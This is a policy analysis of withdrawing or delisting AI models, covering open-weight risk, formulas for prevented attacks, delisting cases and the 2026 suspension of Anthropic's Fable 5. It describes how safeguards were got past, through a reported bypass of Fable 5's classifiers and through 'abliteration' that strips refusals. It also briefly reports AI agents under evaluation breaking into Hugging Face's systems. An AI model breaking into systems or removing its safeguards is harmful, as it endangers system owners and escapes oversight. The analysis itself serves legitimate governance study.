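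On risk alone, the policy exempts the wrong models, because nobody can recall an open-weight model if a problem appears after release. But there were other reasons for the exemption. Closed models were still the strongest at cyberattacks, American officials wanted to support domestic open models, and a Chinese developer has little reason to join a voluntary American programme. The first of these reasons became weaker ten days later, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3.

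Exempt models can still undergo government tests, but the results may come too late to inform the release decision. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI did not complete its assessment until 8 July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Such a rule would give the government time to act but would also burden Anthropic's open competitors.

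The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some of its technical documentation requirements. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

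For open models with systemic risk, Tse and colleagues list duties to evaluate the model, test it with simulated attacks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. A developer can evaluate an open model as thoroughly as a closed one before release, but it can report only the incidents it hears about. Protecting the weights against theft loses most of its purpose once anyone can download them.

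The EU rules also treat someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the provider of the modified version, with a provider's duties. This could make a company responsible for a product it has built on an open model, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who removes the safeguards in secret.

Other rules concern disclosure and do not set a limit on marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to share how they govern AI and reduce its risks. A Chinese national standards committee has called for clearer rules on the risks and prohibited uses of open models, and Chinese developers may also have to consider proposed export rules.

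### Benefits of open release

A release can be worthwhile even if it adds risk. Tse and colleagues group the benefits of open weights into transparency, research, wider adoption and the diffusion of power. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims or study a model's internal workings, some of which an API does not expose. Countries with few AI companies of their own can rely less on foreign suppliers.

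Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is an example of an open-weight model helping the victim of an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, Hugging Face said it turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate after the safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping. An investigator may need a model to examine malicious code or explain how an intruder got in, and these requests can look much like an attacker's.

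The same property can help attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. Its assistance to Hugging Face is therefore hard to separate from assistance to an intruder, and making the model refuse more requests would probably reduce both.

The benefits of open weights also have to be compared with the alternatives. Hugging Face might have obtained similar help from a closed provider with a programme for verified defenders, or from a hosted model with looser safeguards. In that case, publishing the weights of GLM-5.2 saved time but was not essential. If neither alternative was available during the attack, the benefit was much larger. The case shows that an open-weight model was useful to a defender, but one case cannot show how often this happens or how much damage it prevents.

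Cost is easier to measure. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' general index at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. A customer who accepted the slightly lower score would save about 71 percent. But Z.AI offered GLM-5.3 through its own service before it released the weights, so customers could have had much of this saving without open weights. Releasing the weights adds competition among hosts and lets users run the model privately on their own machines and modify it.

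In a 2025 McKinsey survey that CNN cites, 76 percent of respondents expected their organisations to increase their use of open-source AI over the next several years. This is evidence of demand, but it does not measure the value that users would lose if they had only closed models. Download counts do not measure this loss either. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, a figure that combines downloads by hospitals, students, security teams and possibly criminals.

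### Why benefits and risks have no common measure

Kapoor and colleagues do not include benefits in their six steps, and Concordia AI and Z.AI give no formula for weighing them. Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, but expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* says only that the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

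The simplest approach would be to express all benefits and harms in money. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would save its users $200 million a year and would add a small chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The release appears worthwhile if that added chance is below 1 in 5,000 a year, the point at which the expected loss equals the savings. The expected loss is $100 million a year at a chance of 1 in 10,000 and $500 million at 1 in 2,000.

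No existing test can estimate the chance of a disaster that precisely. Even the unusually large laboratory trial with novices could not establish whether language models helped with a typical task. An assessor would also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often defenders would stop them. Each additional estimate makes it easier for a supporter or an opponent of the release to choose plausible numbers that favour the answer they already prefer.

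Better data would not settle how much each benefit and risk should count. There is no agreed way to compare cheaper software, the privacy of medical records and independence from foreign suppliers with deaths from a pandemic. People also disagree about whether a very small chance of catastrophe deserves more weight than its expected harm, especially when the decision is irreversible. A developer can handle part of this disagreement by treating red lines as absolute and weighing benefits only when the risks fall below them, but someone still has to decide where to set those lines.

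The benefits and risks also fall on different people. When Z.AI published GLM-5.3, it stood to gain users and reputation, and its customers gained a capable model they could run themselves. The maintainers of vulnerable software, and the people who depend on that software, bore part of the added risk whether or not they used the model. People who agreed on the total benefits and risks could still disagree about whether Z.AI should have been the one to decide.

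## Calculating what a withdrawal prevents

Withdrawing a model removes its marginal risk temporarily. An analyst can estimate the benefit by subtracting the harm possible with the best substitute from the harm possible with the model, and counting that difference for as long as it lasts.

### A simple formula

For attempted cyberattacks, the calculation is:

Attacks prevented = attempts per month × (success rate with the withdrawn model − success rate with the best substitute) × months

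The number of months is the length of the withdrawal or the time until an open-weight model catches up, whichever is shorter. Once one has caught up, keeping the withdrawn model offline prevents nothing more. The formula is only an illustration, and the attempts and success rates below are invented.

If attackers make 100 attempts a month and succeed 10 percent of the time with the withdrawn model and 8 percent with the best substitute, an 18-day (0.6-month) withdrawal prevents 100 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2 successful attacks. US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted about 18 days. The government issued its directive on 12 June (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), and Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls were over and that it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

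If the substitute instead succeeds only 2 percent of the time and the difference lasts five months, the withdrawal prevents 100 × 0.08 × 5 = 40 attacks. Five months is within the range of recent estimates of lag. The table also shows the results of changing only one of the two inputs.

| Success rate with the substitute | Attacks prevented in 0.6 months | Attacks prevented in 5 months |
|---|---|---|
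| 8% | 1.2 | 10 |
| 2% | 4.8 | 40 |

Duration explains more of the difference between 1.2 and 40 prevented attacks, because five months is about eight times as long as 18 days, while a gap of 8 points is only four times as large as a gap of 2. But whether the withdrawal prevents any attacks depends mostly on the substitute's success rate. If the true rate is 10 percent instead of 8, the withdrawal prevents none, however long it lasts. The same 2-point error matters less when the substitute is weak. A true rate of 4 percent instead of 2 would reduce the number of prevented attacks from 40 to 30.

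The formula also holds the gap constant until the day it closes, but a substitute is more likely to improve in steps. If its success rate rose steadily from 2 to 10 percent over the five months, the average gap would be 4 points and the withdrawal would prevent 20 attacks.

The number of attempts can change too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success separately, because AI can affect all four. A slower substitute might limit attackers to 80 attempts a month. At a success rate of 8 percent, the 18-day withdrawal would then prevent about 2.2 successful attacks instead of 1.2. A cheaper substitute could increase the number of attempts. Fortune (2026) put the price of a million output tokens at $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the lower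 price led attackers to make 125 attempts a month, an 8 percent success rate would give them ten successes a month, the same as before the withdrawal.

### Substitutes without enforceable safeguards

The success rate for the withdrawn model has to be the rate attackers achieved with its safeguards in place. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic said its strategy for Fable 5 was to make jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor the service for successful ones. It required 30-day retention of customer data so it could investigate them. Anthropic claimed that this made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. If so, the gap was close to zero and the suspension prevented very little misuse. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring access, so its claim needs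 independent evidence.

Monitoring can cancel the benefit of a withdrawal when the substitute is nearly as good as the withdrawn model. If attackers would succeed 10 percent of the time on an unmonitored service, and the provider stops one in five of those successes, their actual success rate is 8 percent. Moving them to an unmonitored substitute where they also succeed 8 percent of the time prevents no attacks. If the provider stops three in ten, the actual rate is 7 percent, and the 18-day withdrawal causes 0.6 additional attacks. If attackers succeed only 2 percent of the time with the substitute, the provider would have to stop four in five before the benefit disappeared.

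Providers catch some attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse. These cases cannot show what proportion of attackers the company missed, which the calculation requires. An attacker who moves to a private copy of an open-weight model avoids this monitoring.

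Withdrawing a model can make things worse when attackers have stayed with a monitored service out of habit or convenience and find a better tool only because they have to look for one. An attacker who always picks the most effective tool gains no advantage from a withdrawal, because they would already have switched if the substitute worked better.

There is some evidence of both kinds of attacker. OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that DeepSeek's models are popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and users can customize them. TeamT5 could not always identify the model used in an attack. Hackers who already prefer DeepSeek would lose little if an American service shut down. Transmit Security, a company that sells security products, cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminal forums mentioned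 ChatGPT 550 percent more often than any other model. This suggests that many criminals still use familiar hosted services, although forum mentions don't measure actual attacks.

The best substitute may also be another closed model. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. If Anthropic had withdrawn its model, he could still have used OpenAI's, and OpenAI would still have had a chance to detect him.

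Users who switch may not come back. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6 percent two weeks later, while the share of Z.AI's GLM models rose to 6.7 percent. The analysis lists GLM's earlier share as zero, but its daily figures imply 1 to 2 percent.

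This is weak evidence that the suspension drove people to open-weight models. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 during the suspension and would have gained customers anyway, and Anthropic's share had been only 19.1 percent in the week before Fable 5 came out. The data also covers all customers, very few of whom are attackers, and leaves out anyone running a private copy.

Even a small lasting shift could outweigh the benefit of a short withdrawal. Suppose monitoring had held attackers who make 20 attempts a month to a 7 percent success rate. If they switched to an unmonitored model for a year and succeeded 8 percent of the time, they would succeed 2.4 more times, which is twice the number of attacks prevented in the 18-day example.

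### Effects on defenders, other users and rivals

A shutdown also takes the model away from defenders, unless the provider makes an exception for them. An analyst should therefore subtract the attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model but can't stop with a substitute. If there are three of these a month, the 18-day withdrawal prevents 1.2 attacks but allows 1.8, so it does more harm than good. The five-month withdrawal prevents 40 and allows 15, for a net benefit of 25. Any flaws that defenders repair during the delay count in favour of the withdrawal.

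Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT shows how quickly ordinary users can adapt. The country's data protection authority blocked the service on 1 April over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using data on more than 8,000 people. Among developers affiliated with an organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half over the first two business days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose at the same time.

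The loss was also uneven within those two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear fall in the developers' total activity and no clear effect on developers without an affiliation. *Beyond Code* (2025), which used a different measure, estimated that productivity fell by 8.7 percent in the first week.

Attackers can probably adapt at least as fast as these developers did. However, Italian developers could still reach ChatGPT through a connection in another country, which wouldn't work if a provider shut a model down worldwide. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard also remained available. The Italian results therefore don't show how much of the recovery came from substitutes and how much from evading the ban.

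Withdrawing a model early may also slow down rivals that want to copy it, because they have less time to collect output to train on. Fortune reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models. If the open-weight substitute arrived after six months instead of five, a withdrawal lasting until then would prevent 48 attacks instead of 40, though the extra month is a guess. The delay is likely to be short after a withdrawal of 18 days, because rivals can start collecting output again when the model returns.

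### Published models of delay and substitution

More elaborate calculations exist for the initial decision to release a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares keeping a model under controlled access with several ways of publishing its weights. It assumes that members of each group obtain a substitute at random times, with a constant rate λ, rather than all on a single date. The chance that a member still lacks a substitute after time t is therefore e^(−λt).

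Under the same assumption, an average can replace the fixed number of months in the simple formula. During a withdrawal of length W, an attacker spends an average of (1 − e^(−λW))/λ without either the model or a substitute. If attackers need five months on average to find a substitute and the withdrawal lasts five months, this average is about 3.2 months. It is less than five because some attackers find a substitute early, and those who would have needed longer get the original model back after five months. The withdrawal then prevents about 25 attacks instead of 40.

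Commey also gives attackers and defenders different rates of finding a substitute. A sophisticated attacker may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains free software often cannot. In the paper's main example, attackers need just over a year on average and defenders about 17 months. After one year, the restriction would still be holding back 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders. These rates are assumptions, and the result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers.

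Opportunistic attackers have the fewest alternatives, so a restriction affects them most. It does not affect a state that already has an equally capable model, and Commey concludes that restricting access to stop such a state only takes a tool away from defenders. The restriction is then justified only if the misuse by others that it prevents, plus any irreversible losses it avoids, outweighs what defenders lose. In the five-month example, if a state with its own model made 60 of the 100 monthly attempts, the withdrawal would prevent 16 attacks instead of 40.

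Commey calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs. Controlled access was best in 18.3 percent of them. That figure fell to 7.7 percent with narrower input ranges and rose to 32.3 percent with wider ones, which shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's assumptions. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that restriction is right.

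*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender over software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and turn it into a working attack. The defender has to find the flaw, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it. A developer decides when each side gets a new AI model. If the developer withholds the model from both, they keep using the previous generation and neither gains on the other.

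In these calculations, moving both attackers and defenders from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. Yet the defender's overall result improved only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22 (higher is better). Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before everyone else improved the result by 3.48 compared with a simultaneous release. This suggests that a withdrawal does more good if vetted defenders keep their access.

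Landolt and colleagues leave competition between AI developers to future work, so nobody in their model can switch to a rival's product. This is the most important omission when estimating the effect of a withdrawal. Their estimates of what each AI model can do came from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, rather than direct measurement.

### Measured inputs and guesses

| Input | Evidence |
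|---|---|
| Length of the withdrawal | Known once it ends |
| Time until an open-weight model catches up | Estimated from test scores and release dates |
| Success rates with each model | Measured in simulated attacks, but a guess for real targets |
| Attempts per month | Mostly a guess |
| Proportion of attackers the provider stops | Unknown, because nobody can count those it misses |
| Proportion of attackers who switch, and to which model | Some traffic data for customers in general |
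| Attacks that defenders would have stopped | A guess based on individual cases |

Even the estimates of lag don't cover everything the formula requires, because they leave out the time an attacker needs to find a substitute and get it working. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including that time and the number of attackers who could act only if a model were easy to obtain.

Attempts are hard to count because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine security experts estimated how AI would change a ransomware scenario. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

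An error in the number of attempts changes the estimated size of the withdrawal's effect, but not whether the effect is good or bad. With 500 attempts a month instead of 100, the 18-day withdrawal would prevent six attacks instead of 1.2. An error in the success rates can make a harmful withdrawal look beneficial, or the reverse, so better measurements of those rates would be more valuable than a better count of attempts. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 does not provide them, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. A more useful test would run the same attacks on the closed service with its monitoring active and on a modified copy of the best open-weight model.

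## Withdrawing weights that are already public

Attackers who lose access to a closed model have to use a different one, but when an open-weight model's download page is removed, they can often get the same model elsewhere. Delisting therefore prevents attacks only by people who give up when the page disappears. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 monthly attempts come from such people, and that 2 percent of those 20 would have succeeded. Delisting would then prevent 0.4 successful attacks a month. A low success rate is plausible because someone who cannot find another copy is unlikely to be a skilled attacker.

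### What happens when the page disappears

When the uploader or the hosting site removes a model's page, links to it and programs that fetch the model from that address stop working. A forum user on Hugging Face, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, could not download the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and asked the site to reset a licence setting. A reply explained that the page no longer existed and gave the address of another with the same content.

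After a developer withdraws a model, copies on private machines keep working. Modified versions usually stay online because other people uploaded them to their own pages. Some are complete models, but others are small add-on files that work only with the original, so a new user has to find the original elsewhere.

People who kept the files then upload them again. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers a copy with the same hash as the deleted original. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file changes the hash. A hosting site could use hashes to block exact copies automatically, but a filter that looked only for the original hash would miss the converted version that Comfy-Org also offers, which stores the weights less precisely.

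Commercial hosts decide for themselves whether to continue, and the licence often lets them, since many open-weight licences allow anyone to redistribute the files.

### Early cases, 2023 and 2024

Meta had offered the LLaMA weights only to researchers it approved case by case, but on 3 March 2023 someone leaked them by posting a download link on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that people could soon get the model through several torrents. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central page for a company to remove.

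Meta used a copyright notice dated 20 March 2023, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, to ask the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a script for downloading the weights. GitHub applied the request to the script and all users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the chief executive of Hugging Face also warned users against uploading the weights. These steps came too late to contain the model, and there is no sign that its use fell. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

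Microsoft tried to withdraw WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers in Asia released on 15 April 2024, by deleting it within hours. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), Microsoft required an internal safety board to approve every model before publication. The developers apologised the next day in a post that Android Authority reproduced, and said they had accidentally missed a test for toxicity (offensive or abusive output).

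Several people downloaded WizardLM-2 in the few hours before Microsoft deleted it, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest after the deletion from Reddit users who assumed that the model must be toxic. OctoAI, a commercial host, kept offering the model under another name and had an outside company run a toxicity test, the kind of test it had not had before release. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, where higher is better, and the model it was built on scored 89.46.

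OctoAI was selling access to the model, so it had a reason to publish a good result. The test covered insults, threats and sexual content, so a good score is weak evidence about whether a model helps with crime. But if the result is right, Microsoft withdrew a model less toxic than the one people could already download, and the marginal risk the company was trying to remove may not have existed.

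RunwayML took down the original page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost two years after publishing the model there. Two AI safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum had been asking companies why they hosted image models that may have been trained on real images of child sexual abuse, and the timing led them to believe the removal was a response to their questions.

RunwayML's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page was still up on 25 August 2024, and a community page hosted the model by 7 September, so users waited at most two weeks for a replacement. A year later, the commercial host DeepInfra still offered the model, which its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page describes as the most widely used version.

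This is the only one of the early cases with figures on later use. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, the community replacement, showed 3.77 million monthly downloads in April 2025. By November, Hugging Face showed 2.36 million, a fall of 37 percent. The delisting probably did not cause that fall, which came long after the replacement appeared, when the model was several generations out of date. Without a figure from before the removal, nobody can tell how many users were lost in the first weeks. Even so, millions of downloads a month from a replacement page are strong evidence that the removal did not end widespread use. (Automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly inflate the count.)

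### Removals since 2025

Delisting has more effect when a site removes thousands of obscure models at once. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. Payment companies had put pressure on the site, where people had used such models to make pornography without the subjects' consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and users organised an archive on the chat service Discord.

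404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that volunteers had moved more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so the archive held roughly a tenth of them, though people may have kept or posted others elsewhere. Many users will preserve a famous model like Stable Diffusion 1.5, but a model of a private individual may have only a few users, and its disappearance could matter a great deal to the person it depicts.

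In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration finds and disables the small part of a model's internal workings that controls refusals. After Anthropic abliterated the standard GLM-5.3 in its own tests, the model refused only 6 percent of harmful requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

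Hugging Face prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to the rules quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The removed model apparently broke this rule. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* cites a security publication that found no evidence linking the removal to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

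Close equivalents of the withdrawn model had stayed on Hugging Face, so nobody had to re-upload it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator, available to users who accepted certain conditions. The creator reported that it refused 7.5 percent of harmful requests, close to the figure Anthropic had measured for its own version. A different uploader offered a GLM-5.3 version "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed.

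Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one of these models and left others. It may have acted on the model's stated purpose, since a model without refusals also has legitimate uses, such as authorised security testing. But an uploader can change the stated purpose by editing the name and description, without changing the weights. There are no download figures for the removed version, but a large fall in use is unlikely because such similar models are still easy to download.

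### National blocks on DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot over concerns about how the company handled personal data. In mid-February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea while the privacy regulator there investigated, and restored them in late April. Several other governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, banned DeepSeek from official devices.

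These measures restricted a service but not the weights, so an Italian company could still download R1 or pay a host outside China to run it. This didn't defeat the purpose of the blocks, which was to stop personal data from reaching DeepSeek, because running R1 on a private machine sends DeepSeek nothing. The same measures would do very little to stop someone from using R1 to help with a cyberattack.

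OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* notes that once a Chinese model's weights run on foreign infrastructure, users can bypass or modify the censorship that China requires of public AI services, although some political bias may remain in the model.

### Export rules and published weights

Companies carried out all the delistings described here. If the US government wanted to delist models by law, its own export rules would be the first obstacle. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, have long excluded most published technology and software, meaning material that the public can obtain and share without restriction. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

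The main argument for excluding published weights from export licensing is that a licence requirement cannot keep a file from foreigners who already have it, and would burden American researchers who exchange it openly. The argument against the exclusion is that publishing weights also sends a capability abroad. A company might need a licence to give a model's weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them to the whole world. The government could address this by requiring a licence before publication. Developers would then have to withhold weights by law until they had one.

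Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they apply at the right chokepoints. This means restricting something other than the weights, such as chips or cloud services.

Export law is also a poor fit for models that come from abroad, because an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing the weights. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that the government could press companies to avoid Chinese models without banning them, and that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. Companies need a licence to supply American technology to anyone on that list. A listing could make companies nervous about using a laboratory's models, but it would not delete existing copies. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

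### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing, but it does not limit Hugging Face, which can remove any model it chooses. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

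The argument that publishing weights is protected speech starts from computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish weights partly to exchange ideas, so that others can study how a model works or check a claim about it. A licence requirement would also stop publication in advance, and American courts are especially suspicious of such restrictions.

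The opposing argument is that programmers write and read source code, but nobody writes the billions of numbers in a model one by one, and hardly anyone reads them. Most people download weights to make a machine do something. On this view, restricting weights regulates a tool. Supporters of protection can reply that the developer chose the training data and shaped the model's behaviour, much as an editor shapes an anthology, but it is unclear whether a court would accept the comparison.

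Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict some of them. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A government that wanted to suppress a model useful for cyberattacks could rely on this reasoning, but it would need evidence of serious harm. A marginal-risk assessment would be relevant, since a publisher could argue that removing one copy of a widely available model protects nobody. The defendants in the DeCSS case made a similar argument, and the trial judge issued the order even though he admitted that the argument troubled him.

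### What delisting still achieves

Delisting a model makes it less convenient to obtain, which stops some people. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone. Without ready-made versions, an attacker has to remove the safeguards or find someone who has. The effect would be larger if Hugging Face also removed the equivalents.

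Delisting a model can also end updates from its developer, so copies on mirrors gradually fall behind newer models. This reduces misuse only slightly and slowly, because the model's dangerous abilities are already in the files. Legitimate users can lose more, since their copies may keep flaws that the developer would have fixed.

Withdrawing a model may also warn other companies that hosting it could expose them to lawsuits or prosecution. The warning seems to have had limited effect so far, since OctoAI kept serving WizardLM-2 and DeepInfra kept listing Stable Diffusion 1.5. Companies might react differently to a court order or a criminal case than to a page that disappears without explanation.

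How much this matters depends on the model's size. The table gives approximate download times over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

| Model | Size of the files | Download time | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest K2-Horizon model | 2.2 gigabytes | 3 minutes | A phone |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compressed | 31 gigabytes | 41 minutes | One data-centre chip |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 terabytes | 31 hours | At least two linked servers |

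Delisting a small model is nearly useless, because anyone who wants to keep a copy can also run it without help. A large model is almost as easy to keep, since a 1.4-terabyte model fits on an ordinary external drive. Qazinform quotes a blogger who urges people to save large models now, even if their computers cannot run them.

Running a model is harder than downloading it. Tom's Hardware points out that an abliterated GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to work at a usable speed. If a delisting led the main commercial hosts to drop such a model, many users who could easily download the files would be unable to run it. An attacker with more money and skill could still rent servers and install a private copy.

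## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only as hosted services, so it had no public copies to recall and could shut off both models in one evening. The US government forced the withdrawal after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but argued that other public models gave attackers the same help. Whether the suspension prevented anything depends largely on which of those models is the baseline.

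### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block potentially harmful cyber work. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

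Some officials were uneasy about Mythos before Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier version, and that the administration approved it. It cites Washington Post reporting that the company later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

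In the week of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but also said he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the government overreacted.

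Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat.

A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad or inside the United States. This included foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did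 not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government seems to have wanted this result. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that night after realising the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

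### Restoration and its terms

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the first talks had ended without agreement by the following Tuesday. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told the company its changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic then made more changes.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. By then the approved organisations had been without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 remained restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls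 on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

Anthropic accepted several conditions, according to Lutnick's letter, which Reuters had seen and Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* cites. The company agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for releasing these and future models. Anthropic separately promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. The agencies could then test those models and their safeguards before a broad release.

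The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the service sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

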